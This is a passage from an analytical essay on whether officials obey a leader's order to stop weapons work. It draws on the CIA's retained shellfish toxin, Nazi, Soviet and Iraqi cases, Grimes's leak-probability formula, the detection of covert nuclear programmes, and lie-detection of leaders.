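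None of these is likely to open soon. Russia's official position is now that the Soviet Union had no offensive programme, and FAS notes that divulging information about it is a crime there. Some of the Western evidence is also secret, including an unknown number of CIA reports that could clarify how much the Americans knew when they confronted Gorbachev. If the Russian files open, a plan signed by Gorbachev would confirm Alibek's memory, but a copy of Zaikov's letter with Gorbachev's questions in the margin would be better evidence of what Gorbachev understood.

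## Whether a leader's order to stop is carried out

President Nixon's ban on germ weapons is a better test of whether laboratories obey a leader's order to stop than Gorbachev's decree of May 1990, which contradicted itself. Nixon's wishes were public, and his senior officials say they shared them. Yet in May 1975, more than five years after he extended the ban to toxins, CIA officers found about 11 grams of a banned toxin in one of the agency's storerooms.

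### Nixon's two orders

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, limited American research to defence and asked the Defense Department how to dispose of its stocks. This left some doubt about toxins, which are poisons produced by living things but not themselves alive. After a review, the White House announced on 14 February 1970 that the ban also covered toxins, whether made by biological processes or chemical synthesis. The announcement, reprinted in the Church Committee's *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976), ordered the destruction of all toxin weapons and of any toxin stocks not needed for defensive research. Six days later Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, sent a secret memorandum on the policy to several senior officials, including Richard Helms, the director of the CIA.

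The CIA had its own stock. Since 1952 it had paid a small Army unit at Fort Detrick in Maryland to develop and store poisons and germs for it, under a project called MKNAOMI. The project cost about $3 million over 18 years, but by the late 1960s it did little more than maintain a stockpile. William Colby, who was director when the toxin turned up, told senators that only two or three CIA officers had clearance for the project at any time, and that they wrote very little down (Colby 1975, *Statement by W. E. Colby Director of Central Intelligence*). The agency knew of one operation for which it had issued shellfish toxin, the 1960 flight over the Soviet Union on which the pilot Gary Powers carried some on a suicide pin hidden in a silver dollar. He did not use it.

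Nixon may not have known that the CIA had a stock of toxins. Helms said in the Church Committee's *Testimony of Ambassador Richard Helms* (1975) that he did not recall mentioning it to Nixon, Kissinger or the group that studied the policy for the National Security Council. He added that the CIA would not normally have told such a group about a secret activity. Nixon could have heard of the project as vice-president in the 1950s, but Helms did not know whether he had. If Nixon was never told, he ordered the government to destroy its toxins without knowing that the CIA held any, and his staff had no reason to ask the agency whether it had complied.

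### How the order was passed on

Helms discussed the order with Thomas Karamessines, who ran the CIA's covert operations, and they agreed to end the project. Karamessines said that Sidney Gottlieb, the head of the Technical Services Division, also agreed. By his own account, Karamessines told Gottlieb to have the stock at Fort Detrick destroyed and to send back any such material that the CIA itself held. Gottlieb later reported that he had done this, and Karamessines told Helms.

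All these instructions were oral. Neither the senators nor the CIA could find a written order to look for the toxins or destroy them. Helms defended the practice, saying that an agreement with two colleagues he had trusted for years was "as good as writing it in letters of blood". When Senator Frank Church asked whether he had followed up, Helms said he had not searched facilities and had believed everything was at Fort Detrick anyway.

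Nathan Gordon, a chemist, ran the branch under Gottlieb that looked after the CIA's stock. In the Church Committee's *Testimony of Nathan Gordon*, he says nobody ever ordered him to search for biological agents or destroy them. He had read about Nixon's policy in the newspapers but never saw Kissinger's memorandum. According to Helms, it was too highly classified to be shown to someone at Gordon's level.

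Gordon knew about the ban, however. On 16 February 1970 he drafted a memorandum for Karamessines to send to Helms. It summarised both of Nixon's decisions, then listed the CIA's stock at Fort Detrick, which consisted of ten germs, including anthrax and smallpox, and six toxins, including just over five grams of shellfish toxin. Gordon noted that none of this appeared on the inventory that Fort Detrick was using to plan the destruction, though the Army might destroy it anyway. If Helms wanted to keep it, a private laboratory in Baltimore was ready to store it for no more than $75,000 a year.

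Nobody signed the draft, and Helms and Karamessines both said they had never seen it. According to Gordon, Gottlieb first approved it, but about a day later decided that the CIA should leave the project instead. Gordon then went to Fort Detrick and told the Army it could do what it wanted with the CIA's stock. Some days later, he said, an Army engineer named Charles Senseney telephoned to ask whether the CIA wanted its shellfish toxin back before it went on the list for destruction. Gordon discussed the offer with his project officer, David Boston, and an outside consultant, and they accepted it. They put the toxin in a freezer in the branch's vault and told none of their superiors.

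Senseney instead testified that the head of his division told a colleague to package the toxin because the CIA wanted it back. He supposed, though, that somebody at Fort Detrick had first asked the CIA what to do with it.

The accounts disagree more importantly about the order of events. According to Colby's statement, the toxin had already reached the CIA when Gordon's chief told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the agency's materials, and Gordon passed on the instruction but left out the toxin. If that is right, he received an order to destroy the stock and deliberately evaded it. In Gordon's own account, he gave up the whole stock and only later accepted some of it back. Two sheets found with the toxin list its vials and are dated 18 February 1970, about a day before Gordon thought Gottlieb had made his decision. The date fits Colby's version slightly better, but Fort Detrick was making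 an inventory of its toxins that week, so the sheets may have had nothing to do with the transfer.

Gottlieb could probably have settled the question. Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* reported that the senators had subpoenaed him, but that he had warned he might refuse to answer to avoid incriminating himself. Without his evidence, we cannot tell whether the order to destroy the stock stopped with him or with Gordon. In both versions, though, the instructions that reached Gordon were about Fort Detrick. Karamessines remembered a broader order that also covered the CIA's own premises, but there is no sign that this part went beyond Gottlieb.

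### Why Gordon's branch kept the toxin

Gordon told the senators that shellfish toxin was a chemical, and that Nixon had not ordered the destruction of lethal chemicals. This argument is weak because the February announcement described toxins as chemical substances and banned them anyway. Senator Walter Mondale said the announcement's whole purpose had been to settle this point. Gordon's own draft had also listed shellfish toxin among the materials the ban put at risk. When a senator pointed this out, he replied that his branch had "rethought the question" after the Army's offer.

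He also argued that the order bound only the Defense Department. This argument is slightly stronger, because the February announcement spoke of limiting "military programs" for toxins, and the CIA is a civilian agency. But the sentence about destroying stocks was not limited to military programs, and Kissinger had sent his memorandum to Helms, who said the order certainly applied to the CIA. Still, Helms admitted that he could not have written a directive covering all the distinctions Gordon drew, because he was neither a chemist nor a biologist. A leader who bans a technology will often depend on specialists to say what the ban covers, and some of them will want to keep the material.

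Gordon's branch also had a practical motive. According to Time, it takes 100 pounds of shellfish to make one gram of the toxin, so the store in the vault had taken about half a ton of shellfish and a great deal of laboratory work to produce. The branch chief told Colby's investigators that it made no sense to destroy something so costly when there would be no future source of it. Gordon thought it might be useful for suicide pills or for research on immunisation. He also confirmed that he and his colleagues had discussed whether a new president might one day want such a weapon, though he called this a "philosophical" conversation.

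Many people who had no part in keeping the toxin agreed that it was valuable. Academic researchers asked Colby not to destroy it. After three days of hearings on why the CIA still had the toxin, the Church Committee voted unanimously to suggest that the agency consider donating it to medical research. But nobody at the CIA had done any research with it in the five years since the transfer. A CIA official also told the senators that this amount could kill at least 14,000 people if swallowed.

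Gordon insisted that he was a loyal civil servant who would never have ignored a direct order to destroy the toxin, and this may be true. He read the ban in a way that let him keep what he thought was worth keeping, without setting out to defy the president, and he did not ask anyone senior whether his reading was right. Senator Charles Mathias could not understand why Gordon had agonised over the decision but not referred it to his superiors. The obvious explanation is that Gordon expected them to say no, since Gottlieb had just turned down his proposal to move the stock to Baltimore.

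### What nobody counted

The vault where Gordon put the toxin was a storeroom of about 8 by 10 feet. He testified that he had never inventoried it and did not know of any lethal substances there before the toxin arrived. In fact, it already held several, including about half a gram of shellfish toxin from an earlier delivery. He said he would have been "a darned fool" not to look there if he had received an order to search for banned agents.

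Gordon also did not check what Fort Detrick had sent him. He believed he had accepted the CIA's own five grams, but he had received more than twice that. Of the two sheets found with the toxin, one lists 5.000 grams from a Public Health Service laboratory in Cincinnati and the other lists 5.927 grams from one in Rhode Island. The total, 10.927 grams, matches the amount given for the transfer in the CIA's 1975 inventory. The Rhode Island batch had apparently belonged to the Army. If so, staff at Fort Detrick also saved some Army toxin from destruction by sending it to the CIA, although nobody doubted that Nixon's order applied to the Army. Gordon said he learned of the extra toxin only in 1975. When Senator Richard Schweiker pointed out that the labels were on top of the cans, Gordon had no explanation.

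Most of the ban seems to have worked. Defense Department records indicate that staff at Fort Detrick destroyed the rest of the CIA's stock in 1970. Senseney described cutting up dart launchers with hacksaws and melting them in ovens, and said he had to retrieve parts from a contractor to destroy those too. He said making these things had been much easier than getting rid of them. Anyone checking on the ban at Fort Detrick in 1970 would therefore have seen much real destruction and might reasonably have concluded that staff had obeyed the order.

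### How the CIA found the toxin

In mid-1973 the CIA asked its staff to report any questionable activities, but this did not uncover the toxin. Colby kept repeating the request. By early 1975 a Senate investigation was under way, which gave officers another reason to report what they knew. In late April an officer who was not directly involved in the project told CIA management about the agency's work with Fort Detrick, and two others added details.

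The people who knew about the project thought the Army had destroyed the whole stock, but at first the investigators could find no records to confirm it. They searched the agency's storerooms and found the toxin on 20 May, along with eight milligrams of cobra venom. The officer responsible for the project in 1970 said he had no idea how the toxin had got there. The CIA then reported the discovery to the White House and the chairmen of its congressional oversight committees.

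The toxin had probably not yet put the United States in breach of the BWC, which came into force only in March 1975 and gave members nine months to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use. But a foreign inspector could not have been expected to find a few small bottles in a freezer in a CIA building. The agency's own director found them only because he kept asking until somebody answered.

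Colby said that controls "seem to have existed but not to have been applied". This is generous, because nobody seems to have had the job of checking. Helms relied on Karamessines, who relied on Gottlieb's report that he had carried out Nixon's order. Each had a reasonable basis for trusting the man below him, but none of them had looked in the storeroom.

### Hitler's ban

Hitler, a far more feared leader, also had trouble enforcing a ban. Historians of German germ-warfare research report that in 1942 he forbade preparations for offensive use but allowed work on defence. Some officials continued to pursue offensive weapons. The best known is Kurt Blome, a senior Nazi health official whose institute near Posen used cancer research as a cover. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, encouraged Blome and could protect him in a way that nobody could have protected Gordon.

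Much of this comes from what Blome told Allied interrogators after the war. He had good reason to blame Himmler, who was dead, so the account may exaggerate how far Himmler pushed him. The work did not give Germany a usable germ weapon. But the case gives some reason to doubt that officials will obey an order because they could be killed for disobeying it. Permission for defensive research gave those involved a cover for their work, and Himmler's support made it less likely that anyone would report them.

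### Yeltsin's decree

When Boris Yeltsin banned offensive biological work in April 1992, he had to stop a far larger organisation. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, which draws on interviews with more than a hundred Soviet weapons scientists, describes four levels of secrecy. At the first, most newcomers thought they had taken ordinary research jobs. At the second, managers told them the work was for weapons but served only to defend the country against an American programme. At the third level they learned that the work was offensive, and at the fourth they heard about particular weapons.

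This arrangement would have made Yeltsin's decree easy to evade. A scientist at the second level who read that the president had banned offensive work would have had no reason to stop, because he believed his own work was defensive. His superiors could have kept a project going by not telling him any more about it. Only people at the third level and above would have known they were disobeying, and they also had the most to lose if the programme closed.

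It is much less clear whether the decree was carried out. The American officials who said in 1994 that it had not reached the working levels did not publish their evidence. Foreign specialists visited some of the civilian institutes in the early 1990s, and an agreement that Russia signed with Britain and the United States in 1992 also provided for visits to military sites. But no foreign inspectors could examine the Defence Ministry's institutes at Kirov, Sergiev Posad and Yekaterinburg, where the decree mattered most because they had done much of the weapons work.

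The institutes are still closed to outsiders, and in recent years the US State Department has assessed in its compliance reports that Russia maintains an offensive programme. Russia denies this. Even if the assessment is right, it does not show that anyone disobeyed Yeltsin. He left office at the end of 1999, and a later government could have restarted the work. If military scientists did carry on secretly in 1992, a later government could also have approved their work without anything changing in the laboratories.

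A scientist who objected today would have few ways to tell anyone. Smithson notes that Russia now bans independent media, as the Soviet Union did. Reporters Without Borders ranked Russia 171st of 180 countries for press freedom. A future Russian leader who wanted to end the work probably wouldn't hear from objecting scientists either, because those afraid to speak to a journalist are unlikely to write to the Kremlin.

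### Iraq after 1991

Iraqi officials disobeyed a different kind of order, one to cooperate with inspectors. *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's introduction to a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, states that Iraq secretly destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in the summer of 1991 and disbanded the programmes soon afterwards. In August 1995 Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation with the United Nations inspectors, but officials kept acting as if they had something to hide. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the American-led coalition after the 2003 invasion, also concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991. It found some old chemical munitions but no stockpiles.

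The Iraqis had destroyed the weapons without keeping proper records. This made sense at the time, because a full list would have revealed the weapons Iraq had not declared. But it left the government unable to prove later that the weapons were gone. Many of the inspectors' remaining questions after 1995 were about gaps in the accounts. If Iraq had made a hundred bombs and could show what had happened to eighty, inspectors could not tell from the paperwork whether the other twenty were buried in pieces in the desert or hidden in a warehouse.

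Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes the choice Iraq's leaders faced. United Nations sanctions would stay in place if Iraq kept denying its past work, but each new admission also made it less likely that they would end, because it confirmed that earlier denials had been false. The inspectors eventually forced Iraq to admit that it had made germ weapons. This was a success for them, but it also gave foreign governments good reason to wonder what else Iraq had not admitted.

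Braut-Hegghammer adds that principal-agent problems made the dilemma worse. Iraqi records show officials disagreeing about what to disclose and what to deny. An order to cooperate might have failed because an official who had spent four years hiding documents on instructions from above had to decide whether the new order was sincere or meant only for a foreign audience. If he guessed wrong, he could be punished for revealing too much. Handing over a file could also expose his earlier lies to the inspectors, or to Saddam. Delay would have seemed safer than obeying promptly or openly refusing.

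Foreign analysts tended to read this behaviour as evidence of hidden weapons, partly because they assumed that officials in a dictatorship do what the dictator wants. An example with invented numbers shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Iraq has weapons. She expects evasive behaviour 90 per cent of the time if it does and 30 per cent of the time if it does not. When she sees evasive behaviour, she should raise her estimate to 75 per cent, since 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. But if she knows that frightened officials would be evasive 80 per cent of the time even if Iraq had no weapons, she should raise it only to about 53 per cent.

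Missing records were poor evidence of whether a stockpile had been destroyed. In the spring of 1975, officers told the CIA's investigators that the Army had destroyed the toxins, but the investigators could at first find no records to prove it. They searched and found 11 grams. Iraqi officials also said that their weapons were gone and had no adequate records, but searchers there found almost nothing.

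### Size, motive and detection

The four cases differ greatly in what survived the leader's order, and in how anyone found out.

| Case | What survived the order | Likely motive | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1970–75 | About 11 grams of toxin in a freezer | Its cost and possible future use | Staff answered the director's repeated requests |
| Germany, from 1942 | Some offensive research, but no usable weapon | Officials' ambitions, with Himmler's support | Allied interrogations after the war |
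| Russia, from 1992 | Disputed, because the military institutes are closed | Probably to preserve the institutes and their skills | Unresolved; the American evidence is secret |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Habits of concealment, but no stockpiles | Fear, and the need to protect earlier lies | A search of the country after the invasion |

The CIA case is the best documented but also the smallest. Gordon's branch kept a leftover stock in a freezer for five years, which required no new money, staff or equipment and no further work. The case is strong evidence that a ban can miss a small stock, but it gives little reason to think that a large programme, with thousands of people to pay, could continue against a leader's wishes. If American officials were right about Russia in 1994, parts of the military most likely continued the work on budgets they already controlled, which would put that case between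 a small stock and a large programme.

Disobedience is hard to predict because the motives vary. Blome apparently wanted a weapon that his leader had forbidden, but Gordon said he supported the ban, and many Iraqi officials were probably just trying to stay out of trouble. A leader who looked for disloyal people would have missed most of the people who disobeyed. He would have learned more by asking who had charge of something valuable, and who would have to admit an earlier lie if he obeyed.

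Only the CIA found its own violation, and it took five years. The Allies had to defeat Germany to question Blome, and the United States and its partners invaded Iraq before they could establish that the weapons were gone. It helped that Colby was asking about his predecessors' conduct, because he had little to lose personally from the answer and officers who told him about the project were not accusing him of anything. A leader who has just announced that his own ban is complete is in a worse position to learn of a violation, because anyone who reports a leftover stock is also telling him that he misinformed the public.

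A written order that named the materials would have removed most of Gordon's excuses. If someone from outside his branch had then listed the vault's contents, the half-gram already there would have been discovered in 1970. Dated and witnessed records of destruction would also have shown that the shellfish toxin was not among the materials the Army destroyed. Iraq needed the same kind of records to show that nothing was missing. But in 1991 its leaders presumably did not want them, because the records would have listed weapons that Iraq had never declared.

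## How many people can keep such a secret, and for how long

Only a few people at the CIA knew that Nathan Gordon's branch had kept its toxin, but tens of thousands worked on the Soviet germ-weapons programme. People who think leaders know about prohibited programmes consider size decisive, because the more people share a secret, the sooner one of them will talk. Those who think leaders can be deceived reply that the talk may never reach the leader. Size matters even less if leaders avoid being told, since they can ignore rumours about a programme of any size.

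### A formula for leaks

David Robert Grimes, a researcher then at Oxford, tried to put numbers on this. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) he set out to show that a conspiracy on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon collapse. He assumes that N people know a secret, that each has the same small chance p of leaking it in any year, whether deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it. The chance that nobody leaks in a given year is then (1 − p)^N, and the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this second figure as a constant yearly rate, so the chance of exposure by year t is:

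1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. Edward Snowden exposed the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance after about six years. In the Tuskegee study, government doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for about 25 years before a researcher exposed them in 1972. The FBI used unsound forensic tests for at least six years after an employee, Frederic Whitehurst, began to complain about them. Grimes assumed that each secret had reached at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. He also counted far more people than could have known, including all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency. This gave values of about 0.000004 for PRISM and Tuskegee and 0.000245 for the FBI. He used the lowest value, to give the hypothetical conspirators the best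 chance of keeping their secret, and kept it in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

Suppose 25,000 people keep a secret for 15 years, and each has a probability p of 0.000004 of leaking it in a given year. The chance that nobody leaks in a given year is 0.999996^25,000, or about 0.905, so the yearly rate of exposure is about 0.095. Over 15 years that adds up to 1.43, and the chance of exposure is 1 − exp(−1.43), or about 76 per cent. For 12 people over 5 years, the yearly rate is 0.000048 and the chance of exposure is about 0.02 per cent.

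Within days of publication, a reader posting as nmrqip pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016) that the formula fails if the number of people changes. Some of Grimes's curves showed the chance of exposure falling over time, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published that March, replaced the single rate multiplied by t with the sum of the rates at each moment. The original formula still holds when the number of people is constant, so both examples remain correct. But the Soviet programme grew, and if the number of people who knew rose steadily from zero to 25,000 over the 15 years, the corrected formula gives about a 52 per cent chance of exposure.

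### The Soviet and CIA cases

The party and government created Biopreparat in 1973, and Vladimir Pasechnik defected 16 years later. That is roughly what the formula predicts, although with Alibek's figure of 60,000 people it gives a 96 per cent chance of exposure over 15 years, which makes the secret look unusually well kept. As a crude check on p, one defector in 16 years among 25,000 people is one per 400,000 person-years, or a yearly chance of 0.0000025 per person. This is close to Grimes's lowest value, but a rate based on a single defector could easily be several times too high or too low.

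The CIA case fits Grimes's formula badly. At a generous guess, a dozen people knew about the toxin. Under the formula, the chance of exposure within five years would be almost zero, yet the toxin came to light. For that chance to be 50 per cent, each person would need about a 1.2 per cent chance of leaking per year, roughly 3,000 times Grimes's figure.

Small groups may leak more than he assumed, but a simpler explanation is that the formula covers only leaks started by the people who know, whereas the CIA officers came forward because their director, William Colby, kept asking. When so few people share a secret, whether anyone in authority asks about it probably matters much more than whether 12 or 20 people know.

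### How far to trust the numbers

Grimes had to estimate p from secrets that came out, because nobody can count the ones that didn't. He concedes that this may make his estimate too high. His headcounts, however, lower it. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that counting the National Security Agency's whole workforce assumes that every employee, including the janitors, knew about PRISM. If only 300 people knew, the same calculation gives a p of about 0.0004, a hundred times higher. Grimes thinks that his headcounts lower the estimate more than the missing secrets raise it. That may be true of the scandals he chose, but he has no way to measure the effect of the missing secrets.

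The range of values matters most for groups of middling size, as these results show:

| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure if p = 0.000004 | Chance of exposure if p = 0.000245 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 15 | 76% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4% | 89% |
| 300 | 10 | 1% | 51% |
| 12 | 5 | 0.02% | 1.5% |

By the estimates in both columns, a group of 25,000 would probably fail to keep the secret and a group of 12 would probably succeed, as most people would guess without a formula. For 300 people, the chance of secrecy could be anywhere from near certain to about even. Robbins also notes that none of the three scandals involved a group of only 10 or 20 people, so the bottom row applies rates from large institutions to a very different kind of group.

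The formula also assumes that each person's chance of leaking is independent of everyone else's. In a real programme, people share managers, pay and beliefs about whether the work is right. Suppose that half of all programmes have contented staff, with a p of 0.0000004, and half have discontented staff, with a p of 0.0000076. The average p is still 0.000004, but the chance that a programme of 25,000 people comes to light within 15 years falls from 76 to about 53 per cent. It falls because discontented programmes were already likely to leak, so their higher p raises the average chance of exposure by less than the contented programmes' lower p reduces it. A foreign government that doesn't know which kind it faces should be less confident that size will expose the programme.

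Fear and lack of opportunity both make a person less likely to reveal the secret. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet biological weapons scientist, defected on a trip to Paris that most of his staff could not have taken. A government can keep the risk of a leak low for years by refusing to let scientists travel, but that risk can rise quickly when it relaxes the rules. A long record of secrecy may therefore be weak evidence that the secret will last.

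Compartmentation lowers N instead. Grimes accepts that only people who understand the deception should count, and most newcomers to the Soviet programme thought they had ordinary research jobs. If 5,000 of the 25,000 knew that the work was offensive, the chance of exposure over 15 years drops to 26 per cent. But someone who doesn't understand the secret can still give it away by mentioning an odd building or equipment order to somebody who does. The National Academies, in *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), argue that nuclear workers would be difficult to deceive about their work if everyone knew that the law required the state to declare all nuclear activities. A microbiologist growing anthrax had no such simple test, because the BWC allowed defensive research.

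### Leaks outward and upward

Grimes's formula treats exposure as a single outcome, but a spy's report to a foreign service, a newspaper story and a warning to the leader are separate events, and one can happen without the others.

People associated with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, gave the Soviet Union the project's general outlines and many technical details. According to *Nuclear espionage and AI governance*, the project's leadership cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about preventing espionage. President Roosevelt had approved the project, so it was not hidden from him. But officials with these priorities could keep a secret from their own politicians more successfully than from rival countries.

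A foreign service that learns a secret usually has reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting its source. As the National Academies point out, a state can never be certain how far insiders have compromised its secret programme. Its leader may therefore hear nothing from abroad or from his own security service. Gorbachev did hear from abroad, because the British and American governments chose to confront him, though only in private.

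Press reports are harder for a leader to miss. Mordechai Vanunu, a nuclear technician, made widely publicised claims about Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons, and any head of government could have read them. But a reporter knows only what his source knows. Kurd Wenkel, for example, exposed Captain Lohmann's film company but never found the submarines.

Warnings to superiors can fail even when there are many of them. Between 1992 and 1997 Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI about its forensic work, and they ignored them. Grimes counts the secret's duration from 1992, because the FBI knew about the problem from then on, to 1998, when the public found out. His value of p for this case therefore reflects how long the secret lasted after management knew. He did not measure how long it took the president to find out in any of the three scandals.

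A formula for the chance that the leader finds out would need a different N, counting only the people who speak to him or his staff. Suppose that 25,000 people know about a programme but only 40 of them ever do so. If those 40 are no more likely to talk than anyone else, the chance that one of them tells him within 15 years is about 0.2 per cent. The chance that somebody leaks to an outsider is still close to 76 per cent. If outsiders pass on half of what they learn, the leader has about a 38 per cent chance of hearing the truth from them. The 40 and the half are invented, and some officials should be more likely to tell him because reporting to him is part of their job. Still, the example suggests why a leader may well hear about a large secret programme from an outsider, such as a foreign ambassador, before his own officials tell him.

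### How long covert nuclear programmes stayed hidden

Nuclear weapons programmes provide the best evidence on how long outsiders take to notice. South Africa built six bombs during the 1980s and began dismantling them in July 1990. President de Klerk announced this in March 1993, perhaps more than ten years after the first bomb was built. Until then, RAND notes, the rest of the world had not known that the bombs existed. The National Academies report that the programme employed about 1,000 people in total and never more than 300 at once, though thousands more probably worked in uranium mining and enrichment, which were not secret.

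Other programmes came out in stages. Foreign governments learned of Iran's enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, but the world heard about a second, at Fordow, only in 2009, according to The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility*. The second disclosure took seven years even though Natanz had given every intelligence service a reason to look for more. American officials found Israel's reactor at Dimona while Eisenhower was president, but finding it did not reveal its purpose. According to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*, the reactor's director told visiting American scientists in May 1961 that it was a step towards nuclear power, and Israel went on telling inspectors this for years.

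These dates are only rough guides, because intelligence services may have known earlier and said nothing, and some of their files are still closed. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, on foreign assessments of Israel's programme, notes that a British register of nuclear intelligence reports has several titles blacked out, most of them probably about Israel.

Alex Bollfrass, a researcher at Harvard, used government archives to compare Cold War intelligence estimates of nuclear programmes. He reported in Good Authority in 2018 that British and American estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, but that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. A Pentagon advisory board, however, judged the abilities needed to find undeclared sites inadequate or, more often, non-existent, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped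 to detect emerging nuclear nations*. Both assessments could be right, since an agency that correctly judges the many countries hiding little can be accurate overall and still miss a hidden plant.

Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex programmes. An agency can easily notice a large programme and still misjudge how far it has got, so this finding is compatible with the idea that size gives a programme away. The difference between detecting a programme and judging its progress may also explain a disagreement about civilian nuclear power. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that civilian nuclear power makes outsiders more likely to detect a weapons programme running alongside it, while Bollfrass found that agencies more often misjudged countries that produced nuclear energy. Civilian reactors attract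 attention, but they also provide innocent explanations for much of what outsiders see.

The physical traces a programme leaves depend on the type of work as well as its scale. The National Academies calculate that a reactor making enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year would give off as much heat as a small city, enough for satellites to detect. A centrifuge plant enriching enough uranium for the same number of bombs would fit in a large commercial building and use an ordinary amount of electricity. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of finished weapons. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes.

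In most of these cases, the leader was helping to keep the secret. Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, personally denied to the American ambassador that his country was seeking weapons. The detection times therefore show how long a government can deceive foreigners. Officials acting against their leader's wishes would not have his help with money, customs or the police.

### What could stay hidden from a leader

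A dozen people who already have the material and the money could plausibly hide a project from their leader for as long as nobody asks about it. Gordon's branch kept its secret for five years. The project would have to be modest, such as keeping a stock, preserving designs or running a few experiments in an existing laboratory.

A programme of a few hundred people would be harder to hide. South Africa's bomb programme was about this size and stayed secret from foreigners for years, but it had the government's support. A programme hidden from its own leader would have to pay salaries from a budget that some agency already controlled, and rely on everyone who left, including those with a grievance, not to complain to a minister. This seems possible for a few years in a country with large secret budgets and a new or incurious leader, but the secret would be much less likely to survive an audit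 by somebody from outside the agency. Nuclear weapons would be difficult to make with so few people, because the National Academies think that even an experienced state would need at least several hundred.

If a programme employs thousands of people, officials could not plausibly hide its existence for long from a leader who wanted to know. He would have to approve the money, and sooner or later a defector or a foreign government would probably raise the subject. But a large programme can contain small secrets. If only a dozen people in an organisation of 25,000 know that one production line never closed, the leader is no more likely to hear about it than if those dozen worked alone. He may even be less likely to, because a dozen extra salaries would not stand out in so large a budget.

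## What a leader's promise tells other states

If a dozen officials can hide a stock of poison from their leader, he can promise in good faith to obey a ban that his country is already breaking. A foreign government has to judge whether he means the promise and whether he controls the people who would have to carry it out.

The political scientist Putnam (1988) calls it involuntary defection when a leader means to keep an agreement but cannot enforce it at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, his article on how leaders bargain abroad and at home at the same time, distinguishes this from voluntary defection, in which a government breaks an agreement because it gains by doing so. His examples come mostly from trade and economic policy. Prime Minister Sato of Japan could not deliver on a promise he made to President Nixon during a dispute over textiles. American trade negotiators agreed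 to abolish a method of valuing imports, but Congress failed to ratify the change.

A threat of sanctions may deter a leader who is tempted to cheat, but it does little to stop a laboratory he doesn't control. At the Bonn summit of 1978, where Western leaders exchanged economic promises, negotiators worried much less about cheating than about whether each leader could deliver. The American team had to convince the others that politics at home limited what President Carter could promise on energy, but that he could carry out whatever he did promise.

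Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home that an agreement needs before it takes effect, whether or not anyone votes. If trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has negotiated, they have failed to ratify it. By the same reasoning, Nathan Gordon's branch of the CIA failed to ratify Nixon's ban on toxins when it stored 11 grams of a banned toxin in a freezer. Unlike a vote in Congress against a trade deal, this failure was hidden from both Nixon and foreign governments. Putnam notes that negotiators who knew exactly what their own side would accept would never propose a deal that was bound to fail, but a leader who has never heard of a laboratory does not even know that he needs its cooperation.

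Outsiders can find it hard to tell which kind of breach they are seeing. As Putnam points out, a government that chose to break its word may claim that it was unable to keep it. Shevardnadze's story that the military had misled civilian leaders about the Krasnoyarsk radar was useful to him in this way. Leaders also have reasons to misstate how much they control. A leader benefits from seeming weak during negotiations, because it is hard to push him into a concession he could never get accepted at home, but he benefits from seeming powerful once he wants others to rely on his signature. A foreign government should therefore be wary of what a leader says about his own authority, even if he is otherwise honest.

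### Testing a leader's sincerity

During the Cold War, a few American scientists hoped that machines could at least show whether leaders were being honest. Gerard (1961), in *To prevent another world war*, called his version "truth detection". Technicians from an opposing country or the United Nations would give lie-detector tests to leaders and senior officials who spoke for their countries. A statesman who wanted to be believed could volunteer for a test.

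Suppose the machine never makes a mistake. Analysts think there is an 80 per cent chance that a country has no prohibited programme, a 12 per cent chance that it has one its leader knows of, and an 8 per cent chance that it has one his officials have hidden from him. The leader says he knows of no programme, and the machine shows that he is telling the truth. This rules out a programme he knows of, leaving only the 80 per cent chance of no programme and the 8 per cent chance of a hidden one. The chance that the country has a programme therefore falls from 20 per cent to 8 ÷ 88, or about 9 per cent.

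The result is useful, but officials would know about the test in advance. Jesse Orlansky of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that worked for the Pentagon, saw this difficulty in a secret 1962 study of lie detection. In the version that the Pentagon declassified two years later, *An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability*, Orlansky (1964) observes that key leaders "need not lie" if somebody arranges to keep them ignorant of significant developments.

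Suppose states respond in this way. The overall chance of a programme is still 20 per cent, but this now consists of a 4 per cent chance of a programme the leader knows about and a 16 per cent chance of one he does not.

| | No programme | Programme the leader knows of | Programme hidden from him | Chance of a programme after he passes a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before states adapt | 80% | 12% | 8% | 9% |
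| After states adapt | 80% | 4% | 16% | 17% |

The test is as accurate as before, but a leader passing it now lowers the estimated chance that the state has a programme only from 20 to about 17 per cent. Testing leaders could also make violations harder to stop if states adapt by keeping their leaders uninformed, because a leader cannot end a programme he does not know about.

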